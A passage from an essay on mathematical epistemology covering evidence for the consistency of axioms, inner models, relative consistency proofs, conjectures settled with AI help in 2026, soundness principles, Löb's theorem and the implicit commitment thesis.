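| Half the time 0.1 a year, otherwise zero | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The last row assumes an even chance that a contradiction, if there is one, is too well hidden for anyone to find. The probability of inconsistency therefore never falls below 0.11, however long people search. The first two rows also assume that p stays constant, which is optimistic, since people tend to find the easy contradictions early. Later decades without a contradiction therefore probably add less evidence of consistency than early ones.

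Some contradictions are too long to find. Let φ be the sentence "PA has no proof of this sentence with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If PA had such a proof, φ would be false, and checking the proof within PA would establish ¬φ, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then φ is true, and it can be proved in PA by checking every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. So PA + ¬φ is inconsistent. But a short contradiction in PA + ¬φ would give a short proof of φ, and there is none, so every contradiction must be at least roughly 10¹⁰⁰ symbols long. This theory is artificial, and nobody knows whether the shortest contradiction in a theory that mathematicians would propose for its own sake could be that long.

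The value of p also depends on who searches for a contradiction and how hard they search. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes a recent example from software. For years people found very few bugs that could make the checkers for the proof language Lean accept a false proof. In 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs, and discoveries in Lean's checkers and other proof assistants briefly spiked. These bugs were mistakes in programs rather than in axioms, but the earlier lack of discoveries was clearly due in part to a lack of searching. If a comparable search found no contradiction in large cardinal axioms, their survival would be more informative.

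Use raises p only if it involves the axiom in question. Most of mathematics needs far less than ZFC, so a century of ordinary theorems mainly tests weaker theories, with much less testing of replacement and hardly any of large cardinals. For large cardinals, p depends on the work of a few hundred set theorists with much the same training. Yet some of them have tried to refute the axioms they study, including Jack Silver, who proved basic theorems about measurable cardinals and is known for having looked for a contradiction in them.

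Useful results are not a sign of consistency either. In 1984 Woodin derived determinacy in L(ℝ) from I0. If I0 contradicted ZFC, the two together would also imply that determinacy fails in L(ℝ), and his derivation would have given no reason to believe in determinacy. Nobody could have detected such a contradiction from the conclusion, which set theorists derived from much weaker axioms the following year.

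### Inner models

An inner model can help explain why an axiom is consistent, if it is. Suppose κ is measurable, with an embedding j. Call a subset A of κ large if κ belongs to j(A), and let U be the collection of large subsets. For every A, exactly one of A and its complement is large. We can build a model L[U] in the same way as L, except that the formulas used at each stage can also refer to which of the earlier sets belong to U.

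L[U] satisfies ZFC, and κ is its only measurable cardinal. Silver proved that the generalised continuum hypothesis is true in L[U], which means that no set in L[U] has a size strictly between that of an infinite set and that of its power set. Kunen proved that different choices of U for the same κ give the same model. He repeatedly stretched two such models with their own embeddings until they could be compared. The models could have differed, and a difference might have led to a contradiction. Set theorists instead found a single structure that they can describe in nearly as much detail as L.

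The construction doesn't prove that measurable cardinals are consistent, because it starts by assuming that one exists. If measurable cardinals were contradictory, these theorems would describe nothing. But the construction gives a detailed and orderly description, which the mere failure to find a contradiction does not, and it would be strange for an inconsistent axiom to yield such a description without the inconsistency showing up in it.

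The argument is weaker for larger cardinals. Set theorists have built similar models with many Woodin cardinals but none with a supercompact cardinal, so supercompact cardinals lack this support. But the lack of a model is not much evidence against an axiom. Early attempts to build a model with a supercompact cardinal failed because of the well-ordering of the reals that the model was supposed to have, not because of the cardinal.

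### Relative consistency proofs

A relative consistency proof turns any contradiction in one theory into a contradiction in another. How much this helps depends on which of the two theories people trust more. In *HOL in HOL over a set-theoretic universe*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) built a set-theoretic model of higher-order logic with infinity and choice, which gave a computer-checked proof that the logic is consistent. They note that this guarantee is only relative to a theory about as strong as ZF. The proof would help someone who trusts ZF but doubts higher-order logic, though few people hold that position because higher-order logic is the weaker theory.

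In *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, Carneiro (2026) proved the consistency of ZF in the type theory that Lean is based on. His formalised proof assumes that every statement is true or false but uses no form of choice. In this type theory one can represent sets as trees whose branches from the root lead to the members. The replacement axiom is hard to prove for these trees because it starts with a relation that assigns one set to each member of a given set, and turning that relation into a function is usually done with a choice operator. Logicians had expected that, without such an operator, the type theory would be much weaker than ZF. Carneiro showed that either some stage of the universe is already a model of ZF or a special kind of recursion can compute every ordinal, and in the second case the trees satisfy replacement.

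His theorem is unlikely to make anyone more confident in ZF, which most mathematicians trust at least as much as this type theory. It is more informative about the type theory, because anyone who trusts that theory is committed to the consistency of ZF, even without choice.

New Foundations gained much more from a relative consistency proof. Quine allowed a property to determine a set only if the variables in its definition can be numbered so that, in every statement "x is a member of y", y's number is one more than x's. No numbering works for "x is not a member of x", so the usual derivation of Russell's paradox fails. But the theory still has a set of all sets, and Quine had no picture of a universe in which the axioms would be true. In 1953 Ernst Specker proved that New Foundations refutes the axiom of choice, which made the theory look still more doubtful. *Mathematical Logic*, which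 Rosser refuted, extended the same theory.

For decades, there was little to support New Foundations except that no one had found a contradiction in it. In 1969 Ronald Jensen proved the consistency of NFU, a variant that allows many different objects without members, but his proof did not carry over to Quine's original theory. Randall Holmes later claimed a proof for the original, but it was so intricate that other specialists could not agree on whether it worked. Sky Wilshaw then wrote it out in Lean, and the computer check was complete in 2024.

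The work on the 192-state machine provided a second, different proof that New Foundations is consistent. GPT-6 Astra found a translation that takes theorems of New Foundations to theorems of NFU with an axiom of infinity, and Claude Fable 5.2 formalized the argument in Lean. A contradiction in New Foundations would therefore give one in NFU with infinity, a theory far weaker than ZFC. ZFC proves that NFU with infinity is consistent, and hence that the 192-state machine never halts. ZFC cannot prove that the 230-state machine never halts unless ZFC is inconsistent.

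## How unproved hypotheses have fared

Very few proposed foundations have turned out to be inconsistent, so they are a poor guide to how often confident mathematicians are wrong. Conjectures provide more cases. Mathematicians often believe a statement for decades on evidence short of proof, and when someone finally proves or refutes it, we can see how good the evidence was.

### Patterns that fail very late

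Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x. Carl Friedrich Gauss estimated it by the integral li(x) = ∫₀ˣ dt/log t, and the estimate is too high everywhere anyone has checked. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, for example, and li gives about 78,628. But in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that π(x) exceeds li(x) for some larger x, and that the two switch order infinitely often.

Bernhard Riemann's formula for π(x) explains both the pattern and its failure. On average, li(x) overshoots π(x) by roughly √x/log x. The formula also contains infinitely many waves, which come from the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The waves mostly cancel, but now and then enough of them peak together to outweigh the overshoot. Littlewood's proof guarantees peaks that grow like log log log x times the average overshoot, and log log log x is still below 2 when x has 300 digits.

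In 2000 Carter Bays and Richard Hudson located failures of π(x) < li(x) near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, and Jan Büthe later proved that there are none below 10¹⁹. A direct check would therefore never have found one. The checked cases reflected how typical numbers behave, but people were wrong to infer that the inequality always holds. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak showed in 1994, under two assumptions about the zeros of the zeta function, that li(x) exceeds π(x) for about 99.99997% of all x, measured on a logarithmic scale.

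The Mertens conjecture failed in a similar way. A whole number scores 0 if it is divisible by a square greater than 1, and otherwise +1 or −1 according to whether it has an even or odd number of prime factors. M(x) is the total score of the whole numbers from 1 to x. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured, from a table up to 10,000, that |M(x)| is less than √x for every x above 1. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele refuted this in 1985 by calculating how the waves from 2,000 zeros of the Riemann zeta function could line up. Their proof doesn't identify a counterexample, and Greg Hurst later computed M(x) for every x up to 10¹⁶ without finding one.

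Specialists doubted the Mertens conjecture long before it was disproved in 1985. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that it would imply infinitely many exact whole-number relations among the heights of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and nobody had a reason to expect any. This theoretical evidence against the conjecture was a better guide than the numerical evidence, which supported it. The conjecture also implies the Riemann hypothesis, which is widely believed but unproved, so a false statement had a very desirable consequence.

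### Whether small cases are a fair sample

Alan Baker (2007), in *Is There a Problem of Induction for Mathematics?*, argued that checked cases give almost no support to a claim about all numbers. His main example was Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers had confirmed an enormous number of cases, but all of them involved numbers that were tiny compared with almost all others. Baker considered this sample biased because size often matters in arithmetic, as it does for π(x).

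One reply is that the samples in science are biased too, since every observation comes from the past and nearly all come from near the Earth. Baker can answer that physicists have no particular reason to expect different laws elsewhere, whereas number theorists know of many properties that change as numbers get larger. In *Arithmetic, Enumerative Induction and Size Bias* (2021), Alexander Paseau distinguished several versions of this doubt and raised difficulties for each.

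A stronger reply is that small cases can be the most likely to fail. In 1951 Gödel gave the example of the claim that, for each n above some small number, the decimal digits of π between the nth and the n²th are not all 0. If the digits behave like random ones, the chance of a failure shrinks so quickly that after checking n up to 10, the remaining risk is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰. Goldbach's conjecture is similar. There are 6 ways to write 100 as a sum of two primes, 28 ways for 1,000, 127 for 10,000 and 5,402 for a million, so a failure looks less likely as the numbers grow. Baker himself thought that mathematicians' confidence came from this trend and not from the number of confirmed cases.

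How much evidence a check provides depends on a theory of where failures would occur. The same is true of searching an axiom system for contradictions. Every proof anyone has examined is short compared with almost all possible proofs, and nobody has a theory implying that contradictions are less likely in longer ones.

### Four results in 2026

In 2026 AI systems settled several famous conjectures within months of one another, which gave an unplanned test of mathematicians' confidence.

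| Conjecture | Evidence beforehand | Recorded opinion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős unit distance conjecture | Nobody had found a sufficiently better arrangement in 80 years | Erdős expected it to be true | An OpenAI model refuted it in May |
| Jacobian conjecture | Proofs for special cases, including all maps of degree 2 | Divided, with some specialists openly doubtful | Levent Alpöge and Claude refuted it in July |
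| Exponential Time Hypothesis | No sufficiently fast algorithm, and proofs that some methods are slow | Widely believed | OpenAI and Anthropic models refuted it in October |
| Riemann hypothesis | Over 12 trillion zeros checked, and proofs of analogous statements | Widely believed, though Littlewood thought it false | Alpöge and Claude proved it in November |

The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős arranged points in grids that gave slightly more than n pairs, and he expected no arrangement to do much better. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) gives his proposed limit as n^(1 + C/log log n), for some constant C. The evidence was thin, because the best proved limit, about n^(4/3), did not rule out much better arrangements. OpenAI's model found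 them using algebraic number theory, which few people would have connected with the problem.

The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* traces it to 1884, with its current form dating from 1939, and notes that Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of major problems. Alpöge's counterexample sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

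$$(1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),$$
$$y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),$$
$$2x - 3x^2y - x^3z.$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different points have the same image (Roytburg 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). We can check by hand that (0, 0, −1), (½, −3, 26) and (−½, 3, 26) all go to (−1, 0, 0). The counterexample left the two-dimensional case open.

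Unlike the counterexamples to π(x) < li(x), which are enormous, this one fits on three lines. Mathematicians missed it because there are too many polynomials to try. The lack of a known counterexample can therefore be weak evidence even when a small one exists.

The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeta function's zeros, apart from some obvious ones, lie on a single vertical line. It had better support than a long list of checked zeros. André Weil and Pierre Deligne had proved analogous statements for equations over finite number systems, and the spacing of the zeros matched predictions from random matrix theory. This theoretical evidence distinguished the hypothesis from the Mertens conjecture, which the number of checked cases alone could not have done. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the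 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

Mathematicians also use simplicity as evidence, with mixed results. The fastest possible method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps, and many specialists expected ω to be 2. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, his blog with Lance Fortnow, Bill Gasarch recalls that he thought the August record of 2.37117 was too ugly to be optimal. When OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October, he thought that number was pretty enough to be final. By the end of November, OpenAI had proved that circuits using only arithmetic operations cannot do better, which confirmed Gasarch's guess but ruled out 2, an even simpler number.

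### The Exponential Time Hypothesis as a working axiom

The refuted conjecture most like a new axiom was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for n true-or-false variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has the form "x or y or z", where any of the three may be negated. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Under a stronger version, SETH, no algorithm can do much better than 2ⁿ steps as the clauses get longer.

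Computer scientists rarely know how to prove that a problem has no fast algorithm, so they derived such results from ETH. One example is the problem of finding a clique, a set of points in a network that are all joined to one another:

- Make a point for each of the three options in each clause. Join two points if they come from different clauses and don't contradict each other.
- If there are m clauses, a clique of m points picks one option from every clause without contradiction, so it satisfies the formula. Any way of satisfying the formula also gives such a clique.
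- Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane showed that one may assume that m is roughly proportional to n. A clique algorithm much faster than exponential would therefore give one for 3-SAT and refute ETH.

Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists other results of this kind. For example, SETH implied that no method of finding two perpendicular vectors in a large collection is substantially faster than comparing all pairs. Ryan Williams said in an interview with Peterman, in *MIT Complexity Theorist*, that believing SETH "makes a convenient worldview", because it implies that many textbook algorithms are optimal. Defenders of new axioms call much the same virtue fruitfulness or unifying power.

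Williams did not believe SETH, and he knew that this was a minority view. He also recalled that Impagliazzo had deliberately called it a hypothesis, not a conjecture. Its proposers valued it partly as a way to organise research. An abstract for the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* notes that the two hypotheses would have many consequences whether they are true or false, and that either outcome would give a unified picture.

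The direct evidence for ETH was mostly that nobody had found a fast enough algorithm. Timon Hertli proved in 2011 that 3-SAT takes at most about 1.307ⁿ steps, and *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* still listed 1.307 as the record, to three decimal places, in August 2026. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi had also proved in 1988 that one large family of methods needs exponential time. In a note from about 2024, published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch wrote that he believed ETH because of people's failed attempts and his own opinion, and that he wished for better reasons.

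OpenAI announced its refutation on October 26. Its algorithm takes roughly

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, and the fraction log log n/√log n eventually falls below any constant c. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, whose core a Claude model had found on October 16 without human input. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs. An argument that two AI systems found independently in the same month, and that people could then simplify in days, was not beyond human ability. The 27 years in which nobody found it mostly measured which ideas people had tried.

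Experiments could not have exposed the error either. With base-2 logarithms, the fraction is still about 0.97 when n is a million. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

Because ETH was so useful, it was also easy to overlook how little its consequences supported it. If ETH is true, finding cliques is hard, but finding cliques could be hard even if ETH is false. The same goes for most of the other problems that ETH implies are hard, so decades of failure to solve them faster were only weak evidence for ETH. As Fortnow points out, ETH's consequences may still be true despite the refutation. But they have lost their justification, and researchers now have to examine each one separately.

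The hypothesis P ≠ NP has better support. It says roughly that some puzzles with easily checked solutions cannot be solved fast, meaning in polynomial time. The Cook–Levin theorem shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every puzzle with easily checked solutions. Each failure to find such an algorithm for one of these puzzles is therefore evidence that 3-SAT has none. OpenAI's algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so it does not give fast algorithms for the other puzzles, and it does not improve the best methods for problems such as the travelling salesman.

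### Equivalences did not save the other hypotheses

ETH lacked the recovery theorems that strengthen the case for determinacy, but two other hypotheses that failed in October had something similar. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to 0, which the standard method solves in about n² steps. The other concerned finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, which takes about n³ steps by the standard method. Most specialists believed that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

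Gasarch counts 15 to 20 problems equivalent to each of these hypotheses. Either every problem in a group has a faster algorithm or none does, so the hardness of any one would imply the original hypothesis. People had tried to find faster algorithms for many of these problems, and each failure was evidence that the whole group was hard. Yet Anthropic found algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The equivalences had allowed failed attempts on more problems to count as evidence, but they had not added a different kind of evidence.

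This shows the risk of relying on recovery theorems alone. Woodin's theorem rules out rival axioms with the same consequences, but it gives no reason to believe those consequences. Determinacy has further support that the hypotheses about algorithms lacked. Set theorists derived it from several strong theories that contradict one another, whereas the best-known assumption that implied ETH was SETH, a stronger version of the same conjecture.

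The refutation of ETH also bears on consistency, because it shows that ZFC with ETH as an extra axiom was inconsistent all along. People had explored the consequences of ETH for 27 years, three times as long as Frege's system survived, and had found an orderly theory with no visible contradiction. This weakens the argument that a contradiction in a large cardinal axiom would probably have been found by now. A defender can reply that most consequences of ETH were claims that no fast algorithm exists, which nobody could check independently, whereas a detailed inner model supports measurable cardinals, though not supercompact ones.

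### How much a bad year should lower confidence

Three of the four conjectures in the table were false, but this does not show that most widely believed conjectures are. False conjectures are often easier to settle, so they are likely to be overrepresented among those that AI settles first. One map refuted the Jacobian conjecture and one algorithm refuted ETH, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had to cover infinitely many zeros. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 believed conjectures are true, and that AI refutes 25 of the false ones and proves 25 of the true ones. Half of the settled conjectures would then be false, although only a tenth of all 1,000 are.

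The problems in OpenAI's actual release were also strongly selected. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the early October release covered 372 major problems, fewer than 10% of those its models had attempted. It included a proof of the unique games conjecture, another assumption that many hardness results had used. Gasarch counted himself right about one of his four favourite assumptions. The three that failed all concerned the speed of algorithms and rested on much the same evidence, so their failures are not three independent reasons to distrust such assumptions.

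Confidence is also hard to score because few people recorded it. Gasarch's polls, whose third instalment appears in Hemaspaandra and Gasarch, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, measured belief in P ≠ NP:

| Poll | Respondents | Believed P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61% |
| 2012 | 152 | 83% |
| 2019 | 124 | 88% |

P versus NP is still open, so nobody can say whether the poll respondents were right. Gasarch saw little or no progress on the question between the last two polls. The 2019 poll form offered only yes or no, which may explain why nobody answered "don't know". Even experts who agree on the answer can differ greatly in their confidence. In 2018 Williams gave a 20% probability that P = NP, and Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity (2018), considered that nearly 20 points too high.

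Some experts had been suitably cautious about the hypotheses that were later refuted. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in SETH, though he thought a refutation unlikely in the near future. SETH was refuted ten years later. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (2012), Barak warned against the opposite error of discarding all evidence that falls short of proof. The record supports him to some extent, since theoretical evidence pointed the right way for both the Riemann hypothesis and the Mertens conjecture. It gives much less support to confidence based on a hypothesis's usefulness and on the failure of people with similar training to find a counterexample.

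## From accepting a theory to accepting that it is sound

Many who relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture, knew that it might be false, but few mathematicians feel that way about the axioms of PA. Someone who accepts those axioms would find it odd to doubt their consistency. Yet by the second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). Her reason for believing Con(PA) therefore cannot be a proof from the axioms, and philosophers disagree about whether accepting PA already gives her another reason.

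### Weaker and stronger soundness principles

A soundness principle for a theory T states that what T proves, or some part of it, is true. The main ones, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

| Principle | What it states |
|---|---|
| Con(T) | T does not prove 0 = 1 |
| Existential soundness | If T proves that some number has a property that a computer can check, then some number has it |
| Local schema | If T proves A, then A (one axiom for each sentence A) |
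| Uniform schema | For every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n) (one axiom for each property A) |
| Global principle | Every sentence that T proves is true |

The uniform schema implies everything above it. The global principle is a single sentence, but stating it requires a new word, "true", with its own axioms, because Alfred Tarski proved that truth for arithmetical sentences cannot be defined in arithmetic.

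If a theory T contains PA and Con(T) holds, then every universal sentence T proves is true, but an existential sentence it proves may be false. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but proves the false existential sentence ¬Con(PA).

Existential soundness for PA is equivalent to some statements that do not mention proofs. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, so that 18 becomes $2^{2^2} + 2$. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1, which gives more than seven trillion. Then write the result in powers of 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that such a sequence always reaches 0. PA cannot prove this, and over PA it is equivalent to existential soundness for PA. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* notes that many of the known concrete statements independent of PA have the same strength.

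The paper also corrects the common mistake of assuming that if PA is consistent, Con(PA) must be independent of it. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), but it might still prove the false sentence ¬Con(PA). Existential soundness rules that out. Showing that PA does not refute Goodstein's theorem requires soundness for a still wider class of sentences. So even showing that a soundness principle is independent can require believing a stronger one.

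### Löb's theorem

One might hope that a theory could prove at least part of its own soundness. In 1955 Martin Löb proved that it can do so only for sentences it already proves. His theorem is that if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A. It holds for any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic, and as Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, point out, it is really the second incompleteness theorem applied to T + ¬A:

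- Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A". Let U be the theory T + ¬A.
- U proves ¬A, so it also proves "T does not prove A".
- If U led to a contradiction, then T would prove A, by the usual method of assuming ¬A and deriving a contradiction. U can verify this, so from "T does not prove A" it derives Con(U).
- U therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. This means that T proves A.

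The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, because if T proves A, it also proves "if T proves A, then A". So a consistent T proves its own soundness for exactly the sentences it already proves. Suppose a number theorist wants to prove in PA that any PA proof of Goldbach's conjecture would be correct. She can do this only if PA proves the conjecture itself.

Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to "T does not prove G", and Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to "T proves H". Since T proves the equivalence for H, it proves "if T proves H, then H". By Löb's theorem T proves H, so H is true.

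For any particular number n, PA does prove "if n codes a proof of A, then A". If n codes such a proof, PA proves A, and if it does not, PA proves that it does not. But PA usually cannot prove the general statement that covers every n. An agent that must trust a successor's future reasoning faces the same difficulty.

### Adding soundness over and over

If T cannot prove its own soundness, we can add a soundness principle as an axiom, and then add another for the new theory. Alan Turing studied this process in 1939. Stage 0 is PA, each later finite stage adds the consistency of the one before as an axiom, and stage ω combines all the finite stages. Stage ω + 1 then adds the consistency of stage ω. But a consistency sentence refers to a theory through a description of its axioms, and stage ω can be described in many ways. Turing proved that for every true universal sentence, there is a description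 of stage ω that lets us prove the sentence at stage ω + 1.

A simplified version of the argument, applied to Goldbach's conjecture, shows why this is not a method for settling every universal sentence. Suppose we describe the axioms of stage ω as follows: "For each n, include the axioms of stage n, but if some even number from 4 to n is not a sum of two primes, also include 0 = 1." If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the exception never arises, and the description picks out exactly the right axioms. PA proves that if the conjecture is false, the theory described this way is inconsistent. Stage ω + 1 adds the axiom that this theory is consistent, so it proves Goldbach's conjecture.

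But nobody can tell that this is a correct description of stage ω without first knowing that Goldbach's conjecture is true. Walsh explains that the repeated consistency statements contribute nothing to Turing's proof, because the description already contains the truth of the sentence. Turing saw this and called the theorem "of no value". His example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which one could prove this way only by in effect assuming it. No single way of describing the stages could work for every true universal sentence, because it would give a consistent theory with mechanically recognisable axioms that proved them all, which is impossible.

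Turing conjectured that adding the local schema repeatedly would prove every true sentence of arithmetic. In 1962 Solomon Feferman refuted this but showed that adding the uniform schema repeatedly does prove them all. Pakhomov and colleagues give a new proof that makes the hidden information easy to see. For any arithmetical sentence A, they construct a computable ordering L such that a weak theory of sets of numbers proves "L is a well-ordering if and only if A is true". If A is true, adding the uniform schema once for each place in L, and then once more, gives a theory that proves A. But we can trust the stages along L only if L is a well-ordering, and finding that out amounts to finding out whether A is true. They also show that ω + 1 stages are always enough for true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, …", but ω stages are not.

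A stricter procedure continues only along orderings that earlier stages have proved to be well-ordered. Starting from PA, this yields stronger theories, but it eventually runs out of suitable orderings, as Halbach (2026) points out in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*. Repeating the process therefore extends people's existing trust in PA but doesn't explain where that trust comes from.

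### What accepting a theory commits someone to

Walter Dean calls the claim that anyone who accepts a theory T is also committed to some statements that T does not prove, such as Con(T), the "implicit commitment thesis". The most obvious argument for it is that T's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so everything T proves is true. Logicians can formalize this argument for PA by adding a predicate "true" and axioms for it, such as "a conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are". If the induction axioms also apply to the new predicate, the larger theory proves by induction on the length of proofs that PA proves only truths. But someone who has accepted only PA has not accepted the larger theory's additional axioms.

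In *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*, Nicolai and Piazza (2019) respond by weakening the thesis. They hold that accepting a theory commits people to a fixed core, roughly the basic axioms for truth without the extra induction. This core proves no new arithmetical sentences, so people can accept it and then decide whether to accept Con(PA) as well. The proposal is easy to defend, but it leaves the step to Con(PA) unexplained.

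Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, avoid the concept of truth and derive the uniform schema from two principles:

- **Invariance.** If there is an efficient way to turn proofs in one theory into proofs in another, and a weak theory can verify that it works, then the second theory's commitments include the first's.
- **Generalisation.** If a weak theory can verify that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then "A(n) for every n" is a commitment of T.

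Given a property A, *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022) forms a new theory T′ by adding to T the axiom "if p codes a proof of A(n), then A(n)" for each pair of numbers p and n. T already proves each of these axioms by the case-by-case check described above, so by Invariance T′ has no commitments that T lacks. By Generalisation, T′ is committed to the single statement covering all p and n, which is the uniform schema for A, so T is committed to it too. The paper argues that this explains how justified belief in the axioms of T carries over to the schema.

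Each principle seems weak on its own. Invariance is satisfied if a theory's only commitments are its theorems, and if T consists of ordinary axiom schemas, as PA does, Generalisation alone adds nothing that T cannot prove. A critic can therefore object to combining them. It is reasonable to generalise over sentences that someone accepts as a group, such as the instances of induction. But a person who accepts only T has a separate proof of each axiom added to T′, and may have no reason to believe them all at once.

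Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, holds that someone who reflects on her use of a theory can come to a warranted belief that it is consistent without having a justification for that belief. On his view, consistency is a presupposition of the whole project, and she is entitled to rely on it by default. He claims this only for consistency, but Horsten and Leigh (2017), in *Truth is Simple*, apply the idea of entitlement to stronger soundness principles. Halbach answers that he would not accept an appeal to entitlement in place of a soundness proof in a logic exam, because logicians have made bad mistakes even in stating rules of proof. PA + ¬Con(PA) is also a problem for an unrestricted entitlement, since it contradicts its own consistency sentence.

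### Certainty and lesser degrees of confidence

Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) argues that the thesis holds for theories whose axioms are mathematically certain, meaning that there are no mathematical grounds for doubting them. To doubt "if T proves A, then A", one would need a plausible scenario in which T proves A but A is false. Some axiom of T would have to be false in that scenario, and no such scenario is plausible. A person can follow this reasoning only if she recognises some description of T's axioms as a list of things she accepts.

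Brauer's clearest example of a theory that is certain is Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory without induction. The result matters most for less obvious theories, and Brauer doubts that his argument covers them. If anyone justified in believing T were also justified in believing everything T proves, nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory, because nobody is ever justified in believing that 0 = 1. That is too strict for any ordinary idea of justification. Frege, for example, had good reasons for his axioms before Russell showed him that they were inconsistent.

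A weaker conclusion still follows for degrees of belief. If all of T's axioms are true, then T is sound, so someone who is 90% confident that they are all true should be at least 90% confident in each soundness principle for T. Adding these principles repeatedly doesn't lower this minimum, because if the original axioms are true, so are the principles added at every stage, provided that the stages really are well-ordered. But someone who uses the axioms because they are convenient, without believing that they are true, may have no comparable reason to believe that they are sound.

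### Stopping at one theory

Dean objects that some reasonable people accept a theory and nothing stronger. His first example is finitism, the view that only reasoning about finite objects and constructions is fully secure. Tait argued that finitists can accept exactly the theorems of primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA in which each function comes with step-by-step instructions for computing it. If finitists also had to accept that this theory is consistent, they would have to accept more than finitism justifies. Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA contains all the arithmetical truths people can see directly from their grasp of the natural numbers. Edward Nelson, who tried to prove PA inconsistent, accepted only a theory much weaker than both PA and primitive recursive arithmetic.

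Brauer replies that Tait's finitists can accept each axiom of primitive recursive arithmetic but cannot recognise the theory as a whole, because that would take a general concept of function, which finitism does not allow. They therefore have no description of the theory they accept, and the thesis does not apply to them. Brauer concedes more to Isaacson's view, granting that seeing that PA is sound takes the concept of proof and that a creature could understand numbers without that concept. He therefore restricts the thesis to creatures that have it, as people do.

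These replies save the thesis, but only for someone who accepts the axioms, understands the theory as a whole, and knows what a proof is. Dean is therefore right that someone can coherently accept T without accepting that it is sound. But most mathematicians who use PA can describe its axioms and understand proofs, so they would need some other reason not to accept its soundness.

Halbach raises a different problem, which he calls overthinking. Suppose we add to PA a truth predicate that applies even to sentences containing the word "true", with the usual rules for "not", "and" and "for all". The resulting theory proves no new arithmetic and looks reasonable. Suppose we then add the axiom that everything it proves is true, and keep repeating this step. At every finite stage the theory proves only true arithmetical sentences, but at stage ω + 1 it is inconsistent. If accepting a theory committed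 people to all these stages, accepting a harmless theory would commit them to a contradiction.

This is a serious objection to the thesis in its most general form. It does not affect the case of PA, because if PA's axioms are true, so is everything that the corresponding stages for PA add. A defender could reject the example by calling its theory of truth unreasonable, but Halbach asks what would make it unreasonable, given that its arithmetical theorems are all true. He suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion" in which people informally prove soundness using a concept of truth or a picture of a structure, then forget that they relied on it and attribute the conclusion to the axioms alone.

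### Con(PA) or its negation

The sentence that PA most obviously leaves open is Con(PA) itself, and in 2026 Yong Cheng set out a detailed case for adding it to PA instead of its negation. He offers five reasons:

| Reason | Cheng's argument | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | PA + ¬Con(PA) proves a false existential sentence, and proves that it is itself inconsistent | "False" assumes the ordinary natural numbers |
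| Strength | PA + Con(PA) is stronger than PA, while PA + ¬Con(PA) can be translated into PA | Strength is a virtue only if the theory is consistent |
| Fit with other theories | Consistency is the natural first step up from PA | The pattern among natural theories is an observation, not a theorem |
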